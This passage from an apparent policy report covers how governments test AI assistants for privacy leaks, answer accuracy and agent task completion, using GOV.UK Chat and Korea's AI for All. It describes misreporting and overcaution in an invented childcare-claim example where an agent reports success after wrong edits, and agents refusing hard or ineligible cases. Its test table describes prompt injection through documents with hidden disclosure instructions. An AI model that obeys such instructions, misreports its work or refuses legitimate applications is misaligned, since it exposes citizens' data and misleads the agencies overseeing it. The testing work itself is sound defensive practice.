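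Yet the same regulator wants fewer consent screens. In its online discussion, 88 per cent of 1,333 participants said they had seen repeated consent become a formality, and 94 per cent considered clear notice and the right to refuse at any time more important than consent in advance, according to 최 (2026), in *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표*. The participants were not a random sample, but the complaint is plausible. Under the regulator's plan, a service could rely on another legal basis, such as a contract, to process the ordinary data it needs for a request. Health and biometric data would still require separate consent.

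These positions are compatible if the organisation does most of the checking and the user answers fewer questions. But the distinction between ordinary and sensitive data will be hard to apply to a chatbot, because a message can become sensitive halfway through a sentence. The carer's question is ordinary until the word "dementia", and the software has to process that word to recognise it as a diagnosis. A cautious operator would treat all free text as possibly sensitive and ask for consent to process health data before the first message, although this would add another screen for someone who only wants to renew a passport.

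In Korea too, six of the 15 organisations in Kim's survey of AI developers and users said that the rules for keeping and deleting conversations and an agent's long-term memory were unclear (최, 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*). The regulator planned to publish guidance on agents by the end of 2026. AI for All will open without that guidance unless the regulator publishes it in the first half of December.

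### What a filter for personal details lets through

A filter is the easiest protection to measure. If a service receives 1,000,000 messages a month and 5 per cent contain personal details, a filter that catches 98 per cent of those 50,000 messages lets 1,000 through.

The result depends heavily on what the testers count as personal details. Suppose half of the 50,000 messages contain a detail with a fixed pattern, such as a phone number, and the other half describe a person in ordinary words. A filter that catches 98 per cent of the first half may catch only 20 per cent of the second.

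| Assumption | Caught | Pass through |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches 98% of all 50,000 | 49,000 | 1,000 |
| It catches 98% of the 25,000 with a pattern and 20% of the 25,000 in words | 29,500 | 20,500 |

A service that tested its filter only on phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers could advertise a catch rate of 98 per cent even if the filter often missed other kinds of personal data. A published rate should come with a list of the kinds of data tested. DSIT's record gives no catch rate for the filter on users' questions.

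Filters also stop harmless messages. A 16-digit reference number, for instance, can look like a bank card number. If this filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the other 950,000 messages, 9,500 people will have to rewrite a question that contained nothing private. A stricter filter would let fewer personal details through but make more people rewrite harmless questions.

The size of the test also matters. If testers use 500 messages with personal details and the filter catches 490, the catch rate is 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The filter could be missing anywhere from about 400 to 1,600 such messages each month. To find 500 of them in real traffic, staff would have to read around 10,000 messages, which itself intrudes on people's privacy. Invented messages avoid this but tend to be tidier than real ones. A sensible compromise is to test mostly on invented messages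 and have a few authorised staff check a small real sample.

Real messages would probably contain unexpected personal information. A reader commented on GDS's blog post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) about a payment for their children, and staff had to edit personal information out of the comment. If people post such details on a public blog, more of them will do so in what feels like a private chat.

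### Testing the rest of the system

The other tests should use invented citizens, so that a failure harms nobody.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting another user's data | Log in as one person and try to obtain another's records, through the chat and through the systems behind it | Whether the login controls access, or only the model's refusal | A thief using a valid login |
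| Leakage between sessions | Put a unique phrase in one conversation and look for it in thousands of others running at the same time | Mixed-up memories or temporary files | Faults that appear only under heavier use |
| Hidden instructions | Give the agent a document that contains an instruction to disclose data | Whether the agent tries to obey and whether the system stops it | Attacks the testers did not think of |
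| Deletion | Delete an account and search every store for its data | Forgotten copies | Copies that nobody has listed |
| Log review | Read a sample of stored messages and check who opened the logs | What the filter missed, and staff misuse | Anything the logs do not record |

Services that train a model on users' conversations also need to test the model itself. Deleting the conversations does not remove what the model has learned from them, and the model may repeat a rare detail to a stranger. Testers can put invented details into the training data and later try to make the model repeat them. GOV.UK Chat avoids this risk because nobody trains its model on users' questions.

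Hidden instructions deserve the most attention as services move from chatbots to agents. An agent reads letters, web pages and attachments, and an attacker can put text in them that the model treats as an instruction. *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?* (방, 2026) reports that companies interviewed for the Korean regulator named this kind of attack among the threats. Testers should record both how often the agent tries to disclose personal data and how often the data actually leaves. Kim's survey found designs in which a separate permission system, rather than the model, controls whether personal data may leave. This won't stop a leak if the attacker's address is on the list of permitted recipients, so that list needs testing too.

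GDS has published one measured security result for GOV.UK Chat. During two pilots, with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, its safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful answer. This is encouraging but provides little evidence about privacy, because making a chatbot say something offensive is different from extracting another person's data. Even for the attacks it covers, zero successes in 508 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, if all the attempts were alike. The count may also leave out attempts that nobody noticed, which are the ones most likely to have succeeded. DSIT acknowledges in its own record that no test can guarantee that every such attack will fail.

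If testers run 1,000 conversations and find no leak of personal data, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 leaks in a million conversations. The team therefore needs to run far more conversations through automated tests, and engineers should also inspect the code that keeps sessions apart.

Showing answers sooner can also weaken protection. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in the pilots, partly because more accurate models are slower. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a check on each answer after the model has written it, and according to DSIT's record, this check is expected to catch most personal data that reaches an answer. The team is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which users liked. GDS would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, because a check on the finished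 answer cannot remove personal data that a user has already read. It could check each sentence before showing it, but some personal details may be recognisable only when two sentences are read together.

### Deleting logs or keeping them as proof

A log that contains a diagnosis is a risk for as long as it exists. If 1,000 messages with personal details get past the filter each month, a thief who copies the database will get 12,000 of them from a service that keeps messages for 12 months, but only 3,000 from one that keeps them for three.

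But the log may also be a citizen's only proof. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a man in February that he cannot claim a pension, the operator deletes the conversation in May, and he learns the truth in November. He then can't show what the assistant told him. The Korean ministry is considering letting users of AI for All obtain their records as evidence, according to 서 (2026), *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*. That would help this man only if the operator had kept the records.

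According to its test-phase notice, GOV.UK Chat keeps conversations on its servers for 12 months. Users can clear their conversation history, but this only removes it from the phone. The notice discloses this, and clearing the phone is useful on a shared device. Still, many people who press "clear" will believe that the conversation is gone. The button could say "remove from this phone", with a separate option to request deletion from the servers.

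A government doesn't have to choose one period for everything. It could set different rules for different records, for example:

| Record | How long to keep it | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12 months, or until any complaint is over | Quality staff for 30 days, then only complaints staff |
| What an agent read, sent and received | As long as the citizen can challenge the result | The citizen, the agency and complaints staff |
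| Copies for analysis | 30 days, without login codes | Analysts |

These periods are suggestions, and each country would have to fit them to its own deadlines for appeals. If a user asks the service to delete a conversation early, it should warn them that they may lose evidence and then comply. But it should not delete the record of an application the agent has submitted, because the agency may need that record to correct a mistake.

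The operator also has an interest in how a dispute ends, so it should not be the only one holding the evidence. For example, two companies in AI for All's consortia have faced investigations involving discarded servers. On 7 December, Song said the regulator would consider further sanctions against KT after an investigation into whether the company had concealed a security breach. Police had concluded that KT's false reports and disposal of servers were deliberate and had referred its former head of information security to prosecutors, according to 안 (2026), in *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"*. LG Uplus, a member of Kakao's consortium, disposed of a server before the regulator began investigating it, and the regulator is awaiting the findings of a criminal investigation in that case too. Neither case involves AI for All, and these accounts mention no court ruling on either.

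A digital fingerprint can protect the evidence without giving anyone else the conversation. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single letter. The operator would send it to an independent body on the day of the conversation, and the user could save the text. In a dispute, the body would recalculate the code from the user's copy and check whether it matched. Before calculating the code, the software should add a long random number to the text and save that number with the user's copy. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short message and confirm the guess from its fingerprint. Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text, so the method does not help people who never save their conversations. Most people won't think of saving a conversation until something has gone wrong, so the operator would still need to keep its own copy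 for some months.

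## Testing whether the answers are right

A saved conversation can prove that an assistant misled one person. To find out how often and how badly it misleads people, a government has to ask it many questions and compare the replies with answers officials agreed on in advance.

### Collecting questions and reference answers

The questions should come from the public, for example from call-centre notes, search terms on government websites and letters, once staff have removed personal details. Questions that officials invent tend to be too clear, because officials use the right name for a benefit and mention every fact that matters. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a small test in May with wording closer to ordinary speech. LITRG publishes tax guidance for people who can't afford an adviser. In one of its test questions, someone with a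 pension of £33,000 asks whether they have to return their "heating payment". They mean the winter fuel payment, which people must repay if their total taxable income is above £35,000. But the person mentions only a pension, which may be just part of that income.

A test set needs many vague questions like this one. It also needs questions based on a mistake, such as "When does the council pay my state pension?", and some that official guidance doesn't answer at all. Language models can supply extra questions, but the wording is often stiff and full of keywords, so Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, modelled the style of their generated questions on online forum posts.

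Officials from the responsible agency should write the reference answers. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes how the team compared the chatbot's answers with examples by its content designers, while specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored accuracy. Each reference answer should name the official page it rests on, the date of the rule and any missing fact that would change the result. A second official should answer a sample of the questions without seeing the first answers. If the two disagree, the guidance is probably unclear, and the agency should rewrite the page before blaming the chatbot.

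Test sets also become less useful over time, because benefit rates change and developers who see the same questions every week end up improving the assistant on those questions only. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, removed questions from its knowledge test that were public or had become too easy. A government could keep a third of its questions away from the developers and replace some of them every few months.

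Testers should use the same app as the public. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots through a connection for software developers, OpenAI and Google objected that this didn't represent what ordinary users see. They had an interest in saying so, but the point is fair. Testers should also ask each question several times, because a chatbot can answer it differently on different days.

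### Five scores instead of one

GOV.UK Chat replied to the pensioner, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." It then suggested checking whether their income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. A single mark would not show what was wrong with this reply, so testers should score five things separately.

| Score | What the grader asks | The winter fuel reply |
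|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is every statement true for this person? | Fails, because "no" holds only if the pension is the sole income |
| Completeness | Does it give every condition that could change the result? | Partly, but the condition comes after the "no" |
| Grounding | Does the retrieved text support each statement? | Only the operator can check, because it has the passages |
| Source | Does the link lead to the right official page? | Passes |
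| Proper refusal | Should it have answered, asked for more or declined? | Fails, because it should have asked about other income |

Low scores in different rows call for different repairs. If the links are wrong, engineers should look at the search system. If an answer is wrong although the retrieved text supports it, the page may be out of date. An answer also has to be both correct and supported by its sources. A question-answering task in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) sets this requirement, and answers must cite official decisions by their unique codes.

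The score for refusal has to count both answering questions the guidance doesn't cover and declining questions it covers clearly. An assistant that refuses every hard question can look very accurate on the questions it does answer.

GDS uses six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, which cover most of these scores and add reliability and the risk of embarrassing replies. A change to the system is meant to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. But GDS's published accuracy rate combines several of the criteria. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that failed got part of the question right. The rule is strict, but outsiders cannot tell from the rate how many of the inaccurate answers omitted something and how many were false.

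Testers should also weight errors by the harm they could do. Suppose a wrong office opening time counts 1, a wrong form that delays a payment counts 10, and an answer that makes someone lose a benefit or incur a penalty counts 100. Each assistant in this invented example answered 400 questions:

| | Minor errors | Delays | Serious errors | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 18 | 2 | 0 | 95% | 38 |
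| Assistant B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 97% | 336 |

Assistant B is more accurate but, on these weights, almost nine times as harmful. The weights are a matter of judgement, so a government should set them before the test and publish the number of errors in each class alongside the total.

### Other languages and unusual cases

An assistant can do well in the national language and badly in another that the state has promised to serve. Officials who speak the second language should collect new test questions in it and check the answers. Translating the existing questions isn't enough, because people who speak a minority language may use their own names for a benefit, or the English name in the middle of a sentence. There is little public evidence on this. The CitizenQuery questions are all in English, although GOV.UK also publishes in Welsh. The Open Data Institute, which led the work, plans to add Welsh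 later.

Tests need questions about unusual circumstances because ordinary questions rarely reach the exceptions in a rule. Many rules have the form "you need A, unless B applies, unless C overrides B". *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 such cases, some from British immigration rules and others from invented ones. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, it got none of the 70 right. All the errors they saw that month rejected someone who qualified.

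Giving the model more detailed instructions cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent. A month later, most of the failures had disappeared under the same model name, with no announced change of version. Simpson and his co-authors work for a company that sells a rival method, which turns rules into code, so they have an interest in finding such failures. But a team can easily copy their approach by taking an ordinary case, changing one fact at a time, and checking that the answer changes exactly when the rule requires it. It should repeat this whenever the model might have changed.

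### Grading with a second model

Marking 400 answers by hand at five minutes each takes more than 33 hours, and the team has to do it again after every change. Many teams therefore give a second model the question, the reference answer, the assistant's reply and scoring instructions. GDS does this between rounds of expert review. Simpler software that measures text similarity is a poor substitute because "you qualify" and "you do not qualify" differ by only two words. *OpenGovCorpus*, a forerunner of CitizenQuery with 7,500 questions and answers, found that similarity scores alone missed answers that didn't fit the person asking.

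The grading model makes mistakes too, and its overall agreement with human graders can hide them. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and human experts establish how the grading model handled them:

| | Model passes it | Model flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The model agrees with the experts on 96.6 per cent of the answers, but a grader that passed every answer would agree on 95 per cent. The useful figures are the share of wrong answers the model catches, here 70 per cent, and the share of correct answers it flags by mistake, here 2 per cent. The team can use both to correct the share of all answers the model flagged, which was 5.4 per cent. The true error rate is (5.4 − 2) ÷ (70 − 2), or 5 per cent.

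Measuring the catch rate from a random sample alone would take a lot of human marking, because 100 answers from this assistant would contain only about five wrong ones. The experts should therefore read a large share of the answers the model flagged and a random sample of those it passed, then adjust for the different sampling rates. They should mark the answers before seeing the model's marks. Two experts should mark some of the same answers independently. If they often disagree, the scoring rules are too vague for people or a model to follow.

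Majithia and colleagues checked samples of 100 outputs from their automated system and reported that they aligned strongly with human judgement. The grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models they tested. It scored almost the same as a much larger model from the same family, and they warn that it may have rated its own answers too highly. A government can reduce this risk by choosing a grader from a different developer than the assistant's. People should still read every answer in categories where an error could do serious harm.

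### GOV.UK Chat from its first pilot to its public release

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases. Officials tried it in the first three, which included attempts to break it, and a dozen users tried it in the fourth. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the last phase, a private pilot with 1,000 invited users. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70 per cent found the responses useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. Experts who marked a sample of the answers rated them less favourably, and GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK.

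The prototype failed partly because it handled each web page as a whole, and some pages were too long for the model to process. It also made a few false statements, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A commercial start-up with the same chatbot would have had less of this problem.

GDS then started splitting pages into sections, added filters for unsuitable questions and introduced an explanation for new users. It also put links labelled "check this answer" under each reply (Government Digital Service, *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). A second, much larger pilot began in November 2024 on selected business pages of the website, using OpenAI's GPT-4o models. Its 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. The researchers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, watched 99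 people attempt timed tasks and asked 15 to keep diaries for a week. They found that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased a question, so the team enabled it to ask for clarification.

By the third pilot, in the GOV.UK app in 2025, GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude and changed the search to favour current and authoritative pages. The chatbot could also give a partial answer when the guidance covered only part of a question. Over four weeks, 641 people asked it 2,670 questions.

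| Stage | Users | Questions | Found it useful | Satisfied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% | 80% |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% | 64% | 90% |
| App release, first weeks from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Not given | Not given | "Same level" as the pilot |

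The 80 per cent comes from a minister's written answer to parliament, preserved in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). GDS gives 76 per cent as its earliest benchmark, perhaps from a different set of questions. In March 2026 it published the 90 per cent as its latest figure across all topics, without a sample size. If that figure comes from the 1,338 answers the team reviewed in the app pilot, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. GDS also says the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but its post gives no scores for them.

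The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its remit. If 90 per cent of those answers were accurate, it answered 79 of every 100 such questions accurately and nine inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered. That is a large improvement on the prototype, but nine inaccurate answers per 100 questions may not reassure someone with a tax question.

GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without advertising it, and launched it officially on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy rate. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, and they had to opt in to use the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The 7,800 people who had tried it before the launch were about 1.4 per cent of that number.

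In August, the Government Digital Service team still called the chatbot experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), and new users still saw a warning that it can make mistakes. The team's next priority was to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question. As of 2026, any user of the app can rely on the chatbot for real decisions, but the best published evidence of its accuracy is a single overall percentage with no breakdown by topic or harm.

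LITRG's test suggests what a breakdown might show. The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest did not by itself require a tax return. But it told someone who wanted to give their sister a house that there would be no capital gains tax. The tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be a large bill. LITRG judged accuracy to be below 90 per cent but acknowledged that its sample was small and covered only tax.

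### Why satisfied users may have wrong answers

Between the first pilot and the third, the share of inaccurate answers fell by at least half, from 20 or 24 per cent to 10 per cent. Satisfaction stayed at about 65 per cent. This is only weak evidence that users don't notice accuracy, because the two groups were different and only 45 people answered the survey in the app pilot. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59 to 84 per cent.

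In an experiment, GDS showed 144 people answers at four different speeds, and they were more satisfied when the answers came faster. A government that judged its chatbot by satisfaction could therefore raise its score by switching to a faster but less accurate model.

Satisfaction scores, like user numbers, don't reliably show whether answers are right, because people often can't tell that an answer about benefits or tax is wrong. The person giving a house to their sister would probably have been happy with the chatbot's answer until they received the tax bill. Scores can also fall when an assistant answers correctly, since someone who learns that they don't qualify for a grant may give the answer one star.

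Surveys are still worth running, since people will not use an accurate assistant that they find slow or confusing. They should ask about what users can judge, such as whether they understood the answer and knew what to do next, while experts should decide whether the answer was right.

### Benchmarks built from official guidance

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Two benchmarks from 2026 use official guidance from several countries, and they show different parts of the problem.

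| | CitizenQuery-UK | CIVI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22,066 | 4,097 |
| Official pages used | 2,781 from GOV.UK | 576 from Canada, the United States and Australia |
| Form of answer | Free text | Multiple choice with eight options |
| Models tested | 11, answering from memory | 10, able to search the web |
| Results | Average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 | 45% to 78% correct |

For CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues used a model to write questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. They tested most models on 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on 500. Software split each answer into claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. If an answer makes ten claims and the reference supports six, the answer's precision is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If the reference contains eight facts, the answer's recall is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The score combines the two as 2 × 0.6 ×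 0.75 ÷ (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.87. A good average can conceal very bad answers, most clearly for ChatGPT 5.2. Half of its answers scored above 0.95, but its average was only 0.81, so a substantial number of the others must have been very bad. A user who has had five good answers has little reason to doubt a sixth. The Open Data Institute describes a case in which a model told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't. In another, a model wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order.

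The scores should be read with caution. Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average almost 17 more claims than the reference contained. Against a reference with ten facts, an answer with 27 claims would need about 21 supported claims to score 0.87. That is possible only if the answer repeated itself or the grading model accepted claims that the reference didn't support. Prompting for shorter answers can lower scores. Six models became less wordy when given three examples of the desired style, but five of them then scored lower. A team that tells its chatbot to be brief should run the accuracy test again.

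*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a search tool, which is closer to how people use AI assistants. Questions could have several correct options, and a model had to choose all of them and no others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 78 per cent. Five volunteers with unlimited time and a search engine averaged 93 per cent, but they answered only 150 of the questions. They were also probably more careful than most people, because they came from the researchers' own networks. The leading AI companies have since released stronger models.

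For a government, the most useful part of CIVI is its method for finding out why an answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues took each failed question, switched off search and gave the model the correct official page. If it still failed, it had misunderstood the text, which explained only 2.3 to 4.8 per cent of failures, depending on the model. Otherwise, they checked the record of the original attempt. On average, the models had not searched in 34.5 per cent of failures, had searched but missed the right page in 37.6 per cent, and had found the page but still answered wrongly in about a quarter.

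This suggests that a government chatbot should always search before it answers a question about the rules. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, searched on only 13.5 per cent of the questions. But one search may not be enough, since a single retrieval improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over memory alone, while letting the model search repeatedly improved it by ten points. The models also did worse on local government questions, averaging 57 per cent accuracy, than on federal ones, where they averaged 66 per cent, so a national service that answers questions about councils should test those separately.

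### What models do when they don't know

In both benchmarks the model usually gives an answer, and in CitizenQuery-UK's main test no model declined more than 1.4 per cent of the questions. Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, so a government's choice of model matters. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

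| Model | Setting | Rate | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% | November |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% | October |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% | October |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% | October |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figure comes from the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the model with a 59 per cent rate gives 236 wrong answers and the model with a 4 per cent rate gives 16.

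A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything, so a buyer also needs to look at accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but it is a very small model that presumably knows far less than the leading ones. The highest accuracy in that ranking was only 67 per cent.

The test measures what models remember, whereas a government chatbot fetches official text first. If it fetches the right page, even a model that often guesses may not do so. If the search fails, the model's tendency to guess matters again. Suppose the right page is missing for 8 per cent of 10 million questions. A model that guesses wrongly in 59 per cent of those cases gives 472,000 wrong answers, while one that does so in 4 per cent gives 32,000. Real rates will differ, because clear instructions can make a model more cautious and a page about a similar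 benefit can make it more confident.

A team can remove the right page from the search system for, say, 300 test questions and count how often the assistant says that it can't find the answer. This takes little work, since the team has already recorded the right page for each question.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant answers 380 of 400 test questions correctly, or 95 per cent. Another 400 questions would probably give a slightly different result, so the team should publish a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice, because it also works when the rate is close to 100 per cent. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of questions and z as 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

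(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If 380 of 400 sampled answers are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's accuracy is about 92.4 to 96.7 per cent, so a minister who has promised 95 per cent accuracy can't yet be sure the system achieves it.

The range is much wider for small groups. If only 20 of the 400 questions are in Welsh and the assistant gets 19 right, the rate is still 95 per cent, but the range is about 76 to 99 per cent. Each language and each high-risk topic therefore needs a few hundred questions of its own. A ministry needs about 1,500 questions per assistant to reliably tell one that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 97 per cent of the time, though somewhat fewer may be enough if both answer the same questions.

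Serious errors are rare, so a test may find none. If a system answers 1,000 independent test questions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 0.3 per cent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing the same test. Over 10 million questions, that rate would produce 30,000 serious errors.

At 95 per cent accuracy, the same 10 million questions would produce 500,000 wrong answers of all kinds, or between about 330,000 and 760,000 given the interval above. If 10 million people used AI for All and each asked 20 questions a month, the three services would receive 10 million questions in a day and a half, although most would not be about benefits or taxes.

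These calculations assume that the test questions are independent and resemble what people really ask. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions provide much less evidence than 1,000 different questions, because an assistant that misunderstands a rule will probably fail every rewording of a question about it. If 5 per cent of the test questions concern disability benefits but 20 per cent of the real ones do, the team should calculate the accuracy for each topic and weight it by that topic's share of real questions.

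## Testing whether an agent completes the task

Comparing replies with reference answers can test what an assistant tells people, but not what an agent does in a government system. Suppose Ms Kang, an invented mother of two, asks an agent to apply for childcare support for her younger child from 1 March. It asks sensible questions, thanks her and reports that the application is in. A tester who read only the conversation would pass it. But the agency's records contain this:

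| What to check | Expected | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New claim for childcare support | New claim for childcare support |
| Person | Younger child, aged 2 | Older child, aged 6 |
| Data | 2025 income | 2025 income |
| Start date | 1 March | 3 January |
| Everything else | Unchanged | Ms Kang's phone number deleted |

The agent probably read "1/3" in the American order, as January 3. Because it also deleted her phone number, the agency can't call her about the other two mistakes.

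### Checking the records instead of the conversation

Software can catch such errors by copying the agency's database before each test and comparing the copy with the database afterwards. The agent passes only if the differences are exactly the ones officials expected, which in this case means one new claim with the right content. The team has to exclude details that always change, such as timestamps and reference numbers.

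*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. An agent scores 1 on a task if the final database is identical to the only correct outcome and its replies contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will choose whichever saves her more if the shop's rules don't allow both. The agent has to return the bottle, change nothing else and tell her how much each option would save.

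An agent can make a mistake and still get a perfect score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that it could return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm. A government test should therefore also check the log to verify that the citizen confirmed exactly what the agent submitted. The test should check the log of which records the agent opened too, because an agent could look at a neighbour's tax file without changing the database.

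### A test copy with invented citizens

The tests need a copy of the government system with the same forms, rules and error messages, but with invented people and no connection to the real system. The team resets the copy before every run so that earlier runs cannot affect later ones.

A second model can play the citizens. It receives a description of each person's circumstances, wishes and manner, which the agent can't see. The customer with the water bottle, for example, was in debt, sad and very brief. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes an extension called τ-trait that varies the customers' personalities and adds telecoms and telehealth tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes another extension, τ²-bench, in which both the customer and the agent can operate the system. A government agent needs this kind of test because citizens often must do part of the work themselves, such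 as photographing a lease or approving a login on their phone.

Each card has to lead to one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those with few or no successes, because an ambiguous instruction can cause a good agent to fail. A government team should also have an official complete each task by hand in the test copy.

Most of the test should consist of ordinary applications, or an agent that refuses everything difficult will do well. The rest should cover the situations in which agents are likely to go wrong:

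| Case | What happens in the test | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The applicant has no copy of her lease | A saved draft, nothing submitted, a clear request for the lease |
| Ineligible applicant | Her income is over the limit | No claim, unless she still wants one after an explanation |
| Changed mind | After approving the summary, she asks for April instead of March | One claim, starting in April, with a new confirmation |
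| Outage | The agency's system accepts the claim but fails before it replies | One claim, not two, and an honest message about the delay |
| Request to refuse | She asks the agent to leave out her partner's income | No false claim, and an offer to continue with the true figure |

The correct outcome is hardest to specify when the applicant is ineligible. Many agencies let people apply even if they will probably be refused, because applicants can appeal against a formal refusal. An agent that turns these people away has in effect made the agency's decision. Officials have to decide what the agent should do with ineligible applicants before anyone can score the test, and they may find that their own staff handle such cases inconsistently.

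### Ten steps and eight runs

If each of ten steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds in about 82 per cent of runs (0.98¹⁰). For the task to succeed in 99 per cent of runs, each step would have to succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Real agents can do somewhat better than these figures, because they sometimes notice and correct their errors.

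Repeating a task reveals another weakness. An agent that gets a task right in 90 per cent of runs succeeds eight times out of eight only about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), again if the runs are independent. Yao and colleagues proposed this stricter measure in 2024 and called it pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If a team runs a task n times and c runs succeed, it estimates pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

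pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

With k = 8, a task that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 9 ÷ 45, or 0.2. A task with ten successes scores 1, and one with eight scores about 0.02. Scores therefore average about 0.43 across a set of tasks that each succeed 90 per cent of the time.

The similar-looking measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Over eight runs, the same agent scores 99.999999 per cent. Pass@k suits programmers who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a citizen usually files one application. A buyer should check which of the two measures a supplier is quoting.

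In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks in a single run, but it completed only about 25 per cent of the shop tasks in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the last figure would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so the model must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others nearly every time. Models have since improved so much that these scores are only of historical interest, but the measure is still used, and *CAST* reported results with it in August 2026. A ministry should ask its supplier for current scores for a single run and for all eight runs (k = 1 and k = 8), then repeat the test on its own forms.

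Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different repairs. One may have a one-in-ten chance of failing any task, while another always completes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten. Both succeed in 90 per cent of runs, but their pass^8 scores, which measure how often an agent completes the same task in all eight of eight attempts, are 43 and 90 per cent. The ministry can have officials handle the ten tasks the second agent fails and launch it for the rest, but it can't do this with the first agent because nobody can predict which applications will go wrong.

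When a run fails, the team also needs to know how it failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four common failures in customer service: giving wrong information, breaking a policy, not completing a transaction and misunderstanding what the customer wants. An incomplete transaction is usually easier to notice than a completed one based on a misunderstanding, so a team should report the two separately.

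### What governments learned from testing agents together

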